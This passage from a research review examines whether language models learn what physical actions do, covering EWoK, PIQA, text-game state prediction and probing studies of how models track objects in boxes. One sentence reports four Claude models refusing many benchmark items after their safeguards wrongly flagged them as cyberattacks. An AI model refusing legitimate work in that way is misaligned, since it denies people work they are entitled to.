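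In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), most entries scored close to 50% on EWoK, the score expected from guessing, and the best scored 58.4%. A scoring fault had made some entries appear to reach 60% to 70%. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues' *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports similar scores, between about 47% and 58%, including those of models trained on pictures as well as text. Scores generally rose as the models trained on more text, so the models were learning something.

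Models learn far more about grammar from the same amount of text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that one of the BabyLM challenge's baseline models scored 72% on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, but stayed near chance on EWoK. Both tests use minimal pairs, and guessing scores 50% on each, so the format can't easily explain the difference.

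How a model splits words into pieces may also matter. Charpentier and colleagues describe one entry that reported an improvement of about 20% on EWoK from splitting words at meaningful boundaries, such as "drop" and "-ed", instead of by frequency. If that gain is relative, a model that started near 50% would have reached about 60%. Small differences between entries deserve little weight. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary test for small models, partly because it appears to be noisier than the other tests.

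Children know that dropped things fall long before they have heard 100 million words, and they don't learn it mainly from being told. The BabyLM results suggest that a learner with only text needs many more words, but they don't show how many. The models in the original EWoK study scored higher than the main BabyLM baselines, but they were trained on far more text and were also larger, with at least 1.3 billion parameters compared with 31 to 120 million. Either difference could explain the higher scores. Training one large model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion words, and testing it on EWoK each time, would separate the effect of more text from the effect of size.

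The 2025 challenge also allowed models to learn by interacting with a larger language model that corrected or graded their writing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) notes that no interactive entry beat those that learned from ordinary text. Because the interaction did not involve physical objects, this result does not show whether handling them would help a model learn.

### PIQA and newer tests

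*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists EWoK and the English part of Global PIQA, a late addition, among the tests for the 2026 challenge. The original PIQA, by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020), gives a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white, and two ways of achieving it, only one of which works. When it came out, people got about 95% right and the best fine-tuned model about 77%. Because the question already states the outcome, PIQA tests the choice of a method more than the prediction of consequences, and a model can often choose by recognising advice it has read.

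Success on PIQA also seems to transfer poorly to other tests. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues fine-tuned UnifiedQA on PIQA, its PROST score fell. They suggest that the model had learned PIQA's style and vocabulary more than any physics the two tests share.

Nobody appears to have published EWoK scores for the leading models of late 2026, so the finding that every model trails people applies to open models of 2024 and 2025 at the latest. The nearest recent evidence, *SpatialText* (2026), is about layout rather than events. It tests whether models can answer questions about a scene from a written description. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 81% of all questions correctly and 91% of those that only required finding a stated fact, such as an object's colour. Questions about how objects relate to one another were harder, even when the description contained all the necessary information.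 Spatial relations were also among the weakest domains on EWoK, so this difficulty seems to have outlasted at least one generation of models.

### Whether word statistics exclude knowledge

A model can be sensitive to word statistics and still have real knowledge of events, though this sensitivity is often taken to mean that it has none. "Dropped" goes with "towards the ground" in text largely because dropped things fall, so a model that has learned this association has learned something true about the world. MPCR Lab's *New Paper* reports that Elan Barenholtz recovered the locations of cities and the birth years of historical figures from simple word vectors, which older programs compute from which words appear near each other. These vectors accounted for 71% to 87% of the variation. Barenholtz takes this as a reason to doubt that language models need an internal model of the world to encode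 such facts. The result also suggests that word statistics contain a good deal of information about the world.

The way these tests are scored also gives a reason to expect this sensitivity. The score is the probability of a sentence, and a model trained to predict words has to give rare words low probabilities even when what they describe is certain to happen. Kauf and colleagues found that their models' scores reflected both how plausible an event was and how the sentence was worded. A model can therefore have the relevant knowledge and still fail an item because of an unusual word. EWoK's comparisons remove the effect of the target's own wording from the score, but an unusual word in the context can still distort it.

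Learned associations fail when a situation departs from the usual one. A person who knows why mugs break can also say what happens when someone throws a pillow past a mug. RoBERTa-base clearly lacked this flexibility on PROST, since it could evidently sort fragile objects from sturdy ones but could not apply the word "least". UnifiedQA-3B did both, so the weakness is not inherent to learning from text.

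EWoK could test more directly whether models rely only on word associations. Researchers could score the models on just the items that the bag-of-words baseline gets wrong. A model that uses only the baseline's associations should do worse than chance on these items. If a model does nearly as well as people, it must be using something more than which words go together.

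## Predicting the next state in text games

A text game describes a small world in words and reports what happens when the player types a command such as "turn on sink". Because a program computes each result, researchers can check a model's predictions automatically, as in the simulated house. They can also ask the model for the complete outcome of an action, whereas a minimal pair only tests which of two sentences the model rates as more likely. In games about household objects and simple science, the best models predicted about 60% to 77% of outcomes correctly without training on the game. A small text model trained on the game's own records got 99%.

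*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *text world model* as anything that takes a state and a proposed action and returns a description of the state that would follow. Developers want such models mainly as cheap simulated environments where AI agents can practice, so most of the tests below measure how well a model imitates a particular game program. This overlaps only partly with predicting what happens to a physical object such as a mug.

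### What the action does and what the world does next

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, built ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a dataset of 76,369 transitions from 31 human-written text games. Each game illustrates a piece of science or common sense, such as mixing paint or getting a bath to the right temperature. Wang and colleagues followed the winning sequence of actions in each game and recorded what every valid action would do at each step, including implausible actions. In one example, the player tries to eat a dishwasher, and the only changes in the game come from the passing of time.

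Their main example is a cup standing in a sink. The player turns on the sink, and the game changes the sink's "on" attribute from false to true. The game then runs its own rules for one time step. Because the sink is now on and the cup is in it, the cup fills with water. A stove in the same room stays as it was. Wang and colleagues write the two stages as separate functions:

s_act = F_act(c, s, a)

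s′ = F_env(c, s_act)

Here s is the state before the action, a is the action, and c is the accompanying text, which describes the task and may include the game's rules. The intermediate state s_act has the sink on and the cup still empty, and s′ has the cup full. The second function doesn't take the action as input. To predict the second stage, a model must use the fact that the cup is under the tap, because the command mentions only the sink. PIGPeN's records merge the two stages, so heating a pan and cooking the egg in it count as a single transition.

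Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of the transitions. It received the full state before the action, with every object and attribute in JSON, and one or two worked examples from a different game. In some runs it had to write out the whole new state, and in others only the differences. The table gives the higher of the two formats' exact-match scores, in percent, on transitions where something changed.

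| Rules in the prompt | Direct effects | Effects of the environment | Both in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 77.1 | 38.6 | 59.9 |
| Written by GPT-4 from the game's code | 76.1 | 49.7 | 59.5 |
| None | 70.8 | 24.4 | 54.1 |

GPT-4 did better on both stages together than on the second stage alone because the columns cover different transitions. The last column includes every transition in which anything changed, and in many of these only the direct effect occurs, as when a player takes an apple and the rest of the room stays the same. The middle column includes only transitions in which the world changed by itself. Wang and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 had to predict both stages at once, it tended to miss changes in the environment that it could predict when asked about them separately.

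The scores without rules are the closest this test comes to condition (a), text pre-training alone, although GPT-4 also trained on images. Without the rules, GPT-4's score fell by about six points on direct effects and to half of its best on the environment's effects. The small drop on direct effects is weak evidence of physical knowledge, because the command often contains the answer. For example, a model can match "turn on sink" to an attribute named "on" while knowing little about how sinks work.

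The large loss on the environment's effects is hard to interpret for a different reason. The games track values such as how many time steps food has spent above its maximum storage temperature, and a young bird's food level, which falls by one at each step when nobody feeds it. Someone who understands stoves still couldn't know how many degrees a game's stove warms a pot per time step, because the game's designer picked the number. Without the rules, GPT-4 had to guess such numbers as well as the physics, and the scores don't separate the two. With the rules in the prompt, it handled most true-or-false attributes well, and its errors were concentrated in temperatures, camera settings and whether a light bulb was on.

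### People on the same task

Four of the paper's authors took the same kind of test on five games that were especially hard for GPT-4. They worked from the human-written rules and averaged 80%, while GPT-4 averaged 49%.

The 49% is a poor measure of GPT-4's ability, because Wang and colleagues picked the games it did worst on and then tried to choose transitions so that it failed on half of them. The figure also seems to leave out one game, about taking a photograph, on which GPT-4 scored 0%. Its scores on the other four games were 60%, 35%, 50% and 50%, which average 49%. Including the zero lowers the average to 39%.

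The human score is more informative. People who had helped build the dataset and had the rules in front of them got a fifth of the answers wrong overall, and half wrong in a game about clean energy. The task requires writing out every attribute of about ten objects without a mistake, so it tests clerical accuracy as well as understanding. People presumably know how sinks and cups work, so a model could also know this and score well below 100%. GPT-4's zero on the camera game is harder to explain this way, since people scored 83% on it.

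### The game's wording

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested newer models on five text environments. ALFWorld and SciWorld are the two most relevant to the consequences of physical actions. ALFWorld is a text version of household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. SciWorld, also known as ScienceWorld, is a simulated building with a kitchen, a workshop and a foundry, where players do school science such as measuring a melting point. The model reads the game so far and the player's next command, then has to predict the game's output word for word and whether the player has completed the task.

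The table shows exact-match scores in percent for three of the seven models that Li and colleagues tested without fine-tuning.

| Model | ALFWorld, no examples | ALFWorld, three examples | SciWorld, no examples | SciWorld, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 56.8 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 67.1 | 13.1 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.2 | 63.8 | 40.7 | 56.3 |

Without examples, GPT-5 scored lowest of the seven models on both games, well below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues don't explain this. The reason can't be that GPT-5 doesn't know what actions do in these worlds, because it completed more tasks than any other model when they had the models play the games. GPT-5 completed 91% of the ALFWorld tasks and 68% of the SciWorld tasks, while GPT-4o-mini completed 8% and 13%.

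The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 described the outcomes in its own words. The games use stock phrases, such as "Nothing happens" in ALFWorld and "No known action matches that input" in SciWorld. A model that hasn't seen these phrases in the prompt can correctly predict that an action fails and still get no credit. Adding three examples raised GPT-5's scores by 32 and 36 points. Three examples can't teach a model much physics, but they can show it the game's wording. This explanation is an inference, because the examples may also have taught GPT-5 a few of the game's rules, and nobody has published an analysis of its wrong answers.

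Some of the conventions contradict common sense. In one ALFWorld game, a player standing by a bed with two pillows on it types "pick up pillow 1" and gets the reply that nothing happens, because the game accepts only "take pillow 1 from bed 1". A model that predicts the player is now holding a pillow is wrong about the game's next state, even though its prediction is physically correct.

A prediction can also fail exact match despite getting every fact right. When a player examined a wooden door in TextWorld, another of the five environments, the real game replied "it is what it is, a wooden door", while a fine-tuned model predicted that the door "looks well-built". Li and colleagues therefore describe exact match on TextWorld as a conservative lower bound.

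However, some correct predictions don't require knowledge of physics. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues gave the model a description of the starting state that the player never sees. In one kitchen, it lists cabinet 3 as closed and containing a mug, so when the player opens the cabinet, the model only has to look up what is inside. Providing the description is reasonable, since nobody could guess the contents of a closed cabinet, but a correct prediction here is evidence only of careful reading.

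No study has measured how much exact-match scores depend on wording and conventions overall. GPT-5's gains from three examples suggest that about a third of its predictions depended on wording and conventions, and the share is smaller for Claude. Later studies have started to grade differently. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), the grader is instructed to judge whether a prediction captures what the action does to the world, and to ignore details the predictor couldn't have known, such as the contents of a container the player has just opened. *MemWM* (2026) reports exact match only to illustrate why scores based on surface wording are insufficient. The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) learned to describe ALFWorld's outcomes without the game's item numbers, so exact match would mark it wrong for writing "pillow" where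 the game prints "pillow 1".

### Training on the game's own records

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a text model with about 7 billion parameters, on records of GPT-4o playing the games. Each record, or *trajectory*, covers one attempt at a task, with up to 50 commands and replies. After training on 40,000 trajectories per game, the model scored 99.9% on ALFWorld and 98.6% on SciWorld. Llama-3.1-8B, a text model of similar size, did equally well. Training on about 20,000 trajectories gave nearly the same accuracy, as did using a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters.

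This is close to an experiment the 2021 study didn't run, which was to train T5 on the simulator's transitions written out as text. PIGLeT trained on 280,000 transitions, and 40,000 trajectories probably contain more. With this much data, an ordinary text model learned a household simulator's behaviour almost perfectly, without a separate network for the dynamics. So the gap between PIGLeT and T5 was probably due more to their training data than to their design. The comparison is loose, because ALFWorld's replies are shorter and more repetitive than PIGPeN's lists of 42 attributes, and nobody has run PIGLeT on ALFWorld.

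The result supports learning from outcomes, but it can't distinguish condition (b), text pre-training plus labelled outcomes, from condition (c), training on logged transitions. The two are nearly the same in a text game, since the game's reply is both the simulator's record and the label. The result also doesn't show how much the text pre-training contributed, because Li and colleagues didn't train the same network from random weights. With tens of thousands of formulaic transcripts, a network without pre-training might have learned much of the game too.

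Training doesn't always work this well. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the ByteSized32 games. They first fine-tuned it on 4,237 correct answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They then used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model based on scores for its own answers. The model wrote five answers to each question, a program compared them with the true next state, and the training made the better answers more likely. The prompt always included the human-written rules.

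The table shows exact-match scores in percent. The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the proportions in the other rows.

| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4, no training on the games | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |
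| No-change baseline | 100 | 0 | about 59 |

Wu and colleagues' small model rivals GPT-4 overall, but both score only a few points above the no-change baseline. Reinforcement learning mostly improved the model's ability to recognise when nothing happens. When something did change, the model improved by about 10 points but stayed well behind GPT-4. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity.

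Limited model capacity is probably not the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found that a Qwen model of the same size was sufficient for ALFWorld and SciWorld. The ByteSized32 collection contains 31 games with different rules, and the model had far fewer examples of changes in each. It also had to predict every changed attribute correctly, including counters and temperatures. High scores after training may therefore require many records from the same world, which are easy to collect from a game but much harder to collect from a real kitchen.

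### Errors over many steps

An agent that practices in a world simulated by a model needs the model to make many correct predictions in a row. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. Wang and colleagues applied this to GPT-4's best combined score, 0.599, and found that its chance of getting ten steps in a row right would be 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

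This calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast because it assumes that every step changes something and counts all errors equally, whether they involve the mug the player needs or an object nobody touches again.

To measure the practical effect, Li and colleagues had seven models play each game inside the fine-tuned Qwen's imitation of it, so Qwen based its later predictions on its earlier ones. They then replayed the same commands in the real game to see whether the plans worked. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

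| Game | Played in the real game | Played in the imitation | Imitation's commands replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| SciWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 |
| WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms rearranged | 53.6 | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms or layouts | 56.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 |

In the household and science games, plans made in the model's imitation worked almost as often as plans made in the real game. TextWorld best shows how little exact wording can matter. Only 70.6% of the fine-tuned model's replies were exactly right, yet more than nine out of ten plans worked in the real game. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the model had to invent search results, and many plans failed because WebShop itself stocked different products. When Li and colleagues supplied real search results at the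 start, GPT-4o's plans worked nearly as often as those made in WebShop itself.

The imitation made errors in both directions that the averages don't show. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo completed 50% of its tasks inside the imitation but only 37% when its commands ran in the real game, because the imitation had wrongly reported success in many cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 46% inside the imitation and 58% in the real game, so the imitation must often have reported failure for plans that worked.

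Accuracy over many steps also depends on the player. All the training records came from GPT-4o, and the imitation was least reliable for weaker players, who try commands that GPT-4o rarely would. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4o's records with those of three other models, keeping the total at 4,000. GPT-4o-mini's success rate in the replay rose from 6% to 10%, close to the 13% it managed in the real game. The rise is from about 12 tasks to 20, so the improvement is uncertain, but it fits the earlier point that the choice of actions in a log affects what a model can learn from it. It isn't evidence for condition (d), learning from one's own actions, because the model still learned passively from other players' records.

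The last two rows of the table cover unfamiliar surroundings. Li and colleagues conclude from them that the model learned general dynamics and did not just memorise particular layouts. That seems right, but the test was limited. They report only how well players did, not exact match, and the model again received a description of each new room, including what was in the closed cabinets. The commands and the game's rules for them were the same as in training. The test is comparable to moving the mug to a different shelf, and it doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of object or action absent from its training records.

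Success may also vary with the topic. In *Looped World Models* (2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters had exact-match scores of 87.0% on tasks about electrical conductivity, 66.7% on boiling and 25.0% on freezing after five consecutive actions in SciWorld. The scores of 66.7% and 25.0% suggest that some topics had very few test cases, so the order of the topics may not mean much.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

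A wrong prediction in a text game can mean that the model doesn't know what happens, or that it knows but makes a mistake working it out. *Grid-Bench* isolates the second kind of error by stating every rule in the prompt. The model receives a grid of about 250 cells, the rules, and a list of events, and must give the final value of every cell. In one family of tasks, an object moves in a straight line until it meets an obstacle or reaches a step limit. In one example, the first event moves the object, the second places an obstacle in its path, and the third moves the object again until the obstacle stops it.

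With no events, all six models reproduced the grid almost perfectly. After one event, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 45% after 16 events and 13% after 64. A lack of experience with the physical world can't explain any of these failures, because the prompt contained everything the model needed.

The decline roughly follows the formula pⁿ at first. A model that is right 95.3% of the time on one event should be right about 46% of the time after 16, almost exactly the observed figure. After 64 events, the formula gives 5%, but the actual figure is 13%. This is probably partly because the tasks vary in difficulty. Over histories of 8 to 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79 of 96 problems that involved relabelling a connected patch of cells, but only 17 of 96 that involved growing or shrinking a patch by one layer. The easier tasks keep the average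 up after the model has begun to fail nearly all of the harder ones.

After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 82% of individual cells right, whereas copying the starting grid would have got 51%. So the model had followed much of the history correctly, although most of these grids would score zero on exact match.

Good models no longer have serious trouble applying stated rules for a single step. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models formal rules for 35 games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state perfectly in a version of Reversi and 95% of the time in a version of Bomberman. If a current model wrongly predicts a single throw of a mug, the cause is more likely a missing fact or an unstated convention than an inability to follow the rule. Over dozens of steps, an inability to follow the rules may well be the more likely cause.

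### Effects on things the action doesn't name

The cup in the sink is an example of an object that changes even though the command doesn't mention it. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) sorts a much broader set of tests by this property. Its 1,632 items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. For each item, the model reads a history of actions and replies and predicts the reply to one more action. A program grades the clear cases and a language model judges the rest, which is more forgiving than requiring an exact match.

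The best of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 49.6% of the items. The next table shows how success varied with the reach of the final action.

| What the action changes | Average of 20 models (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5 |
| One thing that it names | 27.1 |
| Two or more things that it names | 27.5 |
| At least one thing that it doesn't name | 5.1 |

GPT-6 Astra passed 34.3% of the items in the last group, and no other model passed more than 8.4%. These low pass rates at first seem to show a more extreme form of GPT-4's weakness in predicting the environment's effects.

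But the items in the last group are also much longer. Nearly all of them are audits that Saban and colleagues generated automatically, and their answers depend on events hundreds of turns earlier. In one audit, the model has to determine whether a request has enough weighted votes. The weights depend on a hidden number that earlier actions set or changed 49 times over 720 turns, and the history never displays it. Grok 4.6 applied the formulas correctly but used the wrong value for the hidden number. Only 14 items in the group depend on recent events, and the models passed about 40% of those, compared with about 4% of the long ones. Fourteen items are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the length of the history matters more than whether the action names the thing it changes. The average also counts refusals as failures, and four Claude models refused many items because their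 safeguards wrongly flagged the items as cyberattacks.

Saban and colleagues included two models built specifically as text world models, and neither did well. Qwen-AgentWorld passed 14.5% of the items and placed 15th, while Patronus AI's Digital World Model passed 5.2% and placed 19th. Saban and colleagues didn't test the general model that Qwen-AgentWorld started from, so its training may have helped even though it still ranked behind larger models. But these results provide no evidence that training a model to predict some environments makes it generally good at predicting others. Training on transitions closed nearly the whole gap for Qwen2.5, which reached 99% on ALFWorld, but ALFWorld is a single closed world whose objects, commands and style of reply all come from the same program.

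Condition (a) remains undecided. Claude's 57% to 65% without examples is limited evidence for it, because the score doesn't measure physical knowledge alone and Claude wasn't trained only on text. ALFWorld has also been public since 2020 and SciWorld since 2022, so large collections of web text may well contain transcripts of both games, and a model trained on them has in effect trained on simulator records. A better test would use a new game and a model whose training data include neither images nor game transcripts. The model would predict each outcome in its own words, and people would grade only what happens to the objects. The prompt could leave out the rules in half of the cases to show which effects the model can predict from what it has read about sinks, stoves and cups.

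## Whether models keep an internal record of changing objects

A model that correctly answers a question about a moved or emptied object may have worked out the object's new state, or it may only have produced words that tend to follow similar text. High scores on predicting the next state in text games don't show which happened, so some researchers examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each word in each layer. Their results suggest that recent models don't keep an up-to-date record of every object. Instead, the models seem to gather the relevant facts when a question names an object. The way they handle removed objects causes predictable mistakes.

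### Probes and interventions

Suppose a chest contains only a key and the player picks it up, but the text never states that the chest is now empty. If a probe can detect from the activations at the word "chest" that the chest is empty, the model has probably combined the two facts. But the probe might have combined them itself. To guard against this, researchers usually use a *linear* probe, which can do little more than take weighted sums, and compare its results with those from an untrained network.

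Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a model may not use the information a probe finds in its activations. To test whether it does, researchers overwrite some of the activations with those from a different text and check whether the model's output changes to match.

### Beakers and a text adventure

Li, Nye and Andreas used both methods in their 2021 study of T5 and BART. They trained the pre-trained models further on either the beaker instructions (a dataset called Alchemy) or transcripts of the text adventure TextWorld. The table shows the percentage of single items and of whole scenes whose state the probe recovered completely.

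| Model or baseline | One beaker | All seven beakers | One game object or pair | Whole game state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, with both kinds of training | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, pre-training only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Best network without pre-training | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| No-change baseline | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The probe decoded a beaker's final state from the activations of the words that described its initial state, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". This is possible because T5 and BART process the whole input at once, so later instructions can affect the activations of earlier words.

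For the intervention, Li, Nye and Andreas used two texts that began the same way, but the first beaker was then drained in one and the second beaker in the other. They took the activations from the first text and replaced the part describing the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second text. The combined activations, which no real text had produced, should represent two empty beakers. The next instruction T5 generated was compatible with both beakers being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the unedited texts.

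Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed these results and found them much weaker than they look. In 87.6% of the beaker cases, the beaker either still had its original contents or was empty. The probe was right on 86.8% of these cases and on only 3.1% of the rest. The intervention used only instructions to drain a beaker, which leave it empty whatever it held before. It may therefore have transferred a trace of the word "drain" rather than a record of the beaker's contents. In the game, always guessing the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%, only 8.4 percentage points below the reported 96.9%.

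The 3.1% may in turn understate what the models had learned. The harder cases also require counting units of liquid and knowing what colour a mixture becomes, and a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. When Li, Nye and Andreas trained a full BART decoder to read out the beakers, it got all seven right 53.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe on BART. A decoder can do some of the reasoning itself, but the same test on an untrained network scored zero. There is fairly good evidence that these models recorded when a beaker had been emptied, and that this affected what they wrote. It is much less clear that they tracked other changes to the contents.

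### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed a task without these shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, each of which puts an object into a box, removes one or moves one. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". No single operation reveals a box's full contents, and the objects are ordinary things whose names give no clue to where they end up. This invented example has only three boxes:

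| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | mug | egg, key | book |
| Put the spoon into Box 1 | mug, spoon | egg, key | book |
| Remove the key from Box 2 | mug, spoon | egg | book |
| Move the mug from Box 1 to Box 2 | spoon | egg, mug | book |

The correct answer for Box 2 is the egg and the mug. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the opening description, which would give the egg and the key. Only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models did clearly better. One of them, text-davinci-003, still gave the correct contents for more than a quarter of the boxes that had been through seven operations.

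After fine-tuning on labelled examples, T5 was almost perfect on new puzzles with the same wording, and it got about half of the changed boxes right when the test used almost none of the words from training. The same network, fine-tuned from random weights, mostly answered that the box was empty. This resembles the control missing from the 2022 retest, since both networks had labels and only one had pre-training. The comparison is good evidence that pre-training helps a network learn to track objects, though the network without pre-training might have done as well with more than one pass through the examples.

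The GPT-3.5 models had been trained on a large amount of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained their success, because writing a working program requires tracking the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this by comparing open models with versions given further training on code. Code helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but made little difference to the smallest Llama 2 model or to Gemma. Further training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. Among boxes affected by at least one operation, the best model got 64.9% right. The study did not include a model given the same amount of further training on ordinary prose, so some of the gain could come from additional training of any kind.

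Code may matter less when the text reads like a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories about people tidying a room and tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation in which the character picks up an object from the right place. Pythia, an open model, reached human level on this test with only 410 million parameters, and two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes. People reading under time pressure averaged 79% on a similar two-choice test, after Drożdż and Heilbron excluded the five of 48 participants who scored below 50%. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words changed the models' accuracy by no more than three points, so the models weren't relying on where keys or books usually go.

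The smallest successful models may have succeeded partly because of how the test was worded. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print for the two simplest levels, the wrong continuation mentions more places that haven't appeared in the story, so a model that simply favours repeated words would choose correctly. The printed examples for the harder levels don't have this flaw. All the models were trained on some code, so the study can't show whether prose alone is enough.

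### Gathering facts when asked

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the box task to test how models arrive at their answers. If a model keeps a running record like the table above, its activations at the end of the text should encode the contents of every box. If it works out the contents only after reading the question, they should encode only those of the box the question asks about.

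Probes were trained on the activations at the last word of the prompt, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". Probes trained to predict which box each object was in stayed below 0.3 accuracy in CodeLlama-13B, where chance is about 0.12. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the box named at the end of the prompt reached nearly 0.9.

These two figures exaggerate the contrast, because one probe chooses among eight answers and the other between two. Most of the objects in a puzzle are also not in the box in question, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right perhaps six times in seven. Recall and precision are more informative. At the end of the question, the probe found 63% of the objects in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects it picked were there (precision). When Tang and colleagues looked for a box's contents just after an instruction changed them, recall was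 29% and precision was 13%. This supports their conclusion that the model combines the facts late.

They also tested whether the model applies the changes one after another from layer to layer. If it did, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They found no such order and concluded that the model combines the relevant facts in parallel.

Interventions on other models support the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied four Gemma and Llama models on puzzles in which two boxes swap contents. Overwriting the activations just after the swap affected the answer less than overwriting them where the model answers. The models seem to store that a swap took place, then use this to look up the object in the original description of the other box. Each of the main puzzles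 had only one swap, so the result may not hold for long sequences.

### How removal goes wrong

For a model that works this way, removing an object is harder than adding one. In the example above, the egg, the key and the mug all appear in the text together with Box 2, and the model has to leave out the key. Tang and colleagues found a mark, which they call a "remove tag", in the activations at the word for the removed object. When they erased the mark, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect, which suggests that the mark applies to the object wherever it is, not only in that box.

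The original task can't reveal this flaw because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote new puzzles in which suppressing an object everywhere gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often, in percent, the models wrongly left the object out.

| Puzzle | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
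| There are pills in Box 0 and Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

The pills are the clearest test, because a person might well read the instruction about the hat as a slip and take the hat out of Box 3. Models also omit objects for other reasons, but erasing the mark restored the object in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills, so the mark probably caused most of them. Erasing it restored the object in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with the peach, where the model also has to take account of the order of the two instructions. Llama almost never failed on the peach, so it must have some way of overriding the mark.

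Most of this evidence comes from prompts without worked examples, and models do badly on these. Llama-3.1-70B got 29% of boxes exactly right after one change, compared with 91% when the prompt included two examples. The lower score is partly because a prompt ending in "the" doesn't allow the answer "nothing". Tang and colleagues report similar suppression when the prompt includes examples. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best systems of late 2026 may not share the flaw.

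### Comparing the two accounts

Li, Nye and Andreas describe their models as simulating the state of each object, while Tang and colleagues describe theirs as collecting facts on demand. Both could be right about the models they studied. In T5 and BART, the activations for a beaker's description can reflect later instructions, whereas Llama and Gemma process text strictly from left to right, so their activations for the opening description can't reflect anything that comes after it. Li, Nye and Andreas also looked for each beaker's state at the words describing that beaker, while Tang and colleagues looked for the states of all seven boxes at a single word. Nobody appears to have run the removal puzzles on T5 or BART.

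For the left-to-right models that now dominate, the evidence for gathering facts on demand is stronger than the evidence for simulation. The evidence for gathering facts on demand includes interventions on several models and errors that researchers predicted before observing them. The earlier evidence for simulation comes largely from cases in which the beakers were unchanged or empty.

A model that gathers facts only when they are needed is still doing more than producing likely words. If it finds the egg, the key and the mug and leaves out the key, it has used what this particular text says, and familiar word combinations do not easily explain the results with made-up words. A model can also use a correct method without keeping a running record. Li, Guo and Andreas trained models to work out the order of objects after a series of shuffles. The models learned to combine neighbouring shuffles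 into longer ones, in some cases using a shortcut, and the researchers found no sign that the models simulated the shuffles one by one.

### Bookkeeping and physical knowledge

The box task states every change outright. "Move the mug from Box 1 to Box 2" has the same effect whether the mug is steel or ceramic, and putting a rock into the box with the egg never breaks the egg. A model can therefore solve every puzzle without knowing what breaks, melts or spills. GPT-3's low scores are evidence that it tracks objects poorly, but not that it lacks this physical knowledge, since a model that has it can still lose track of what is in seven boxes.

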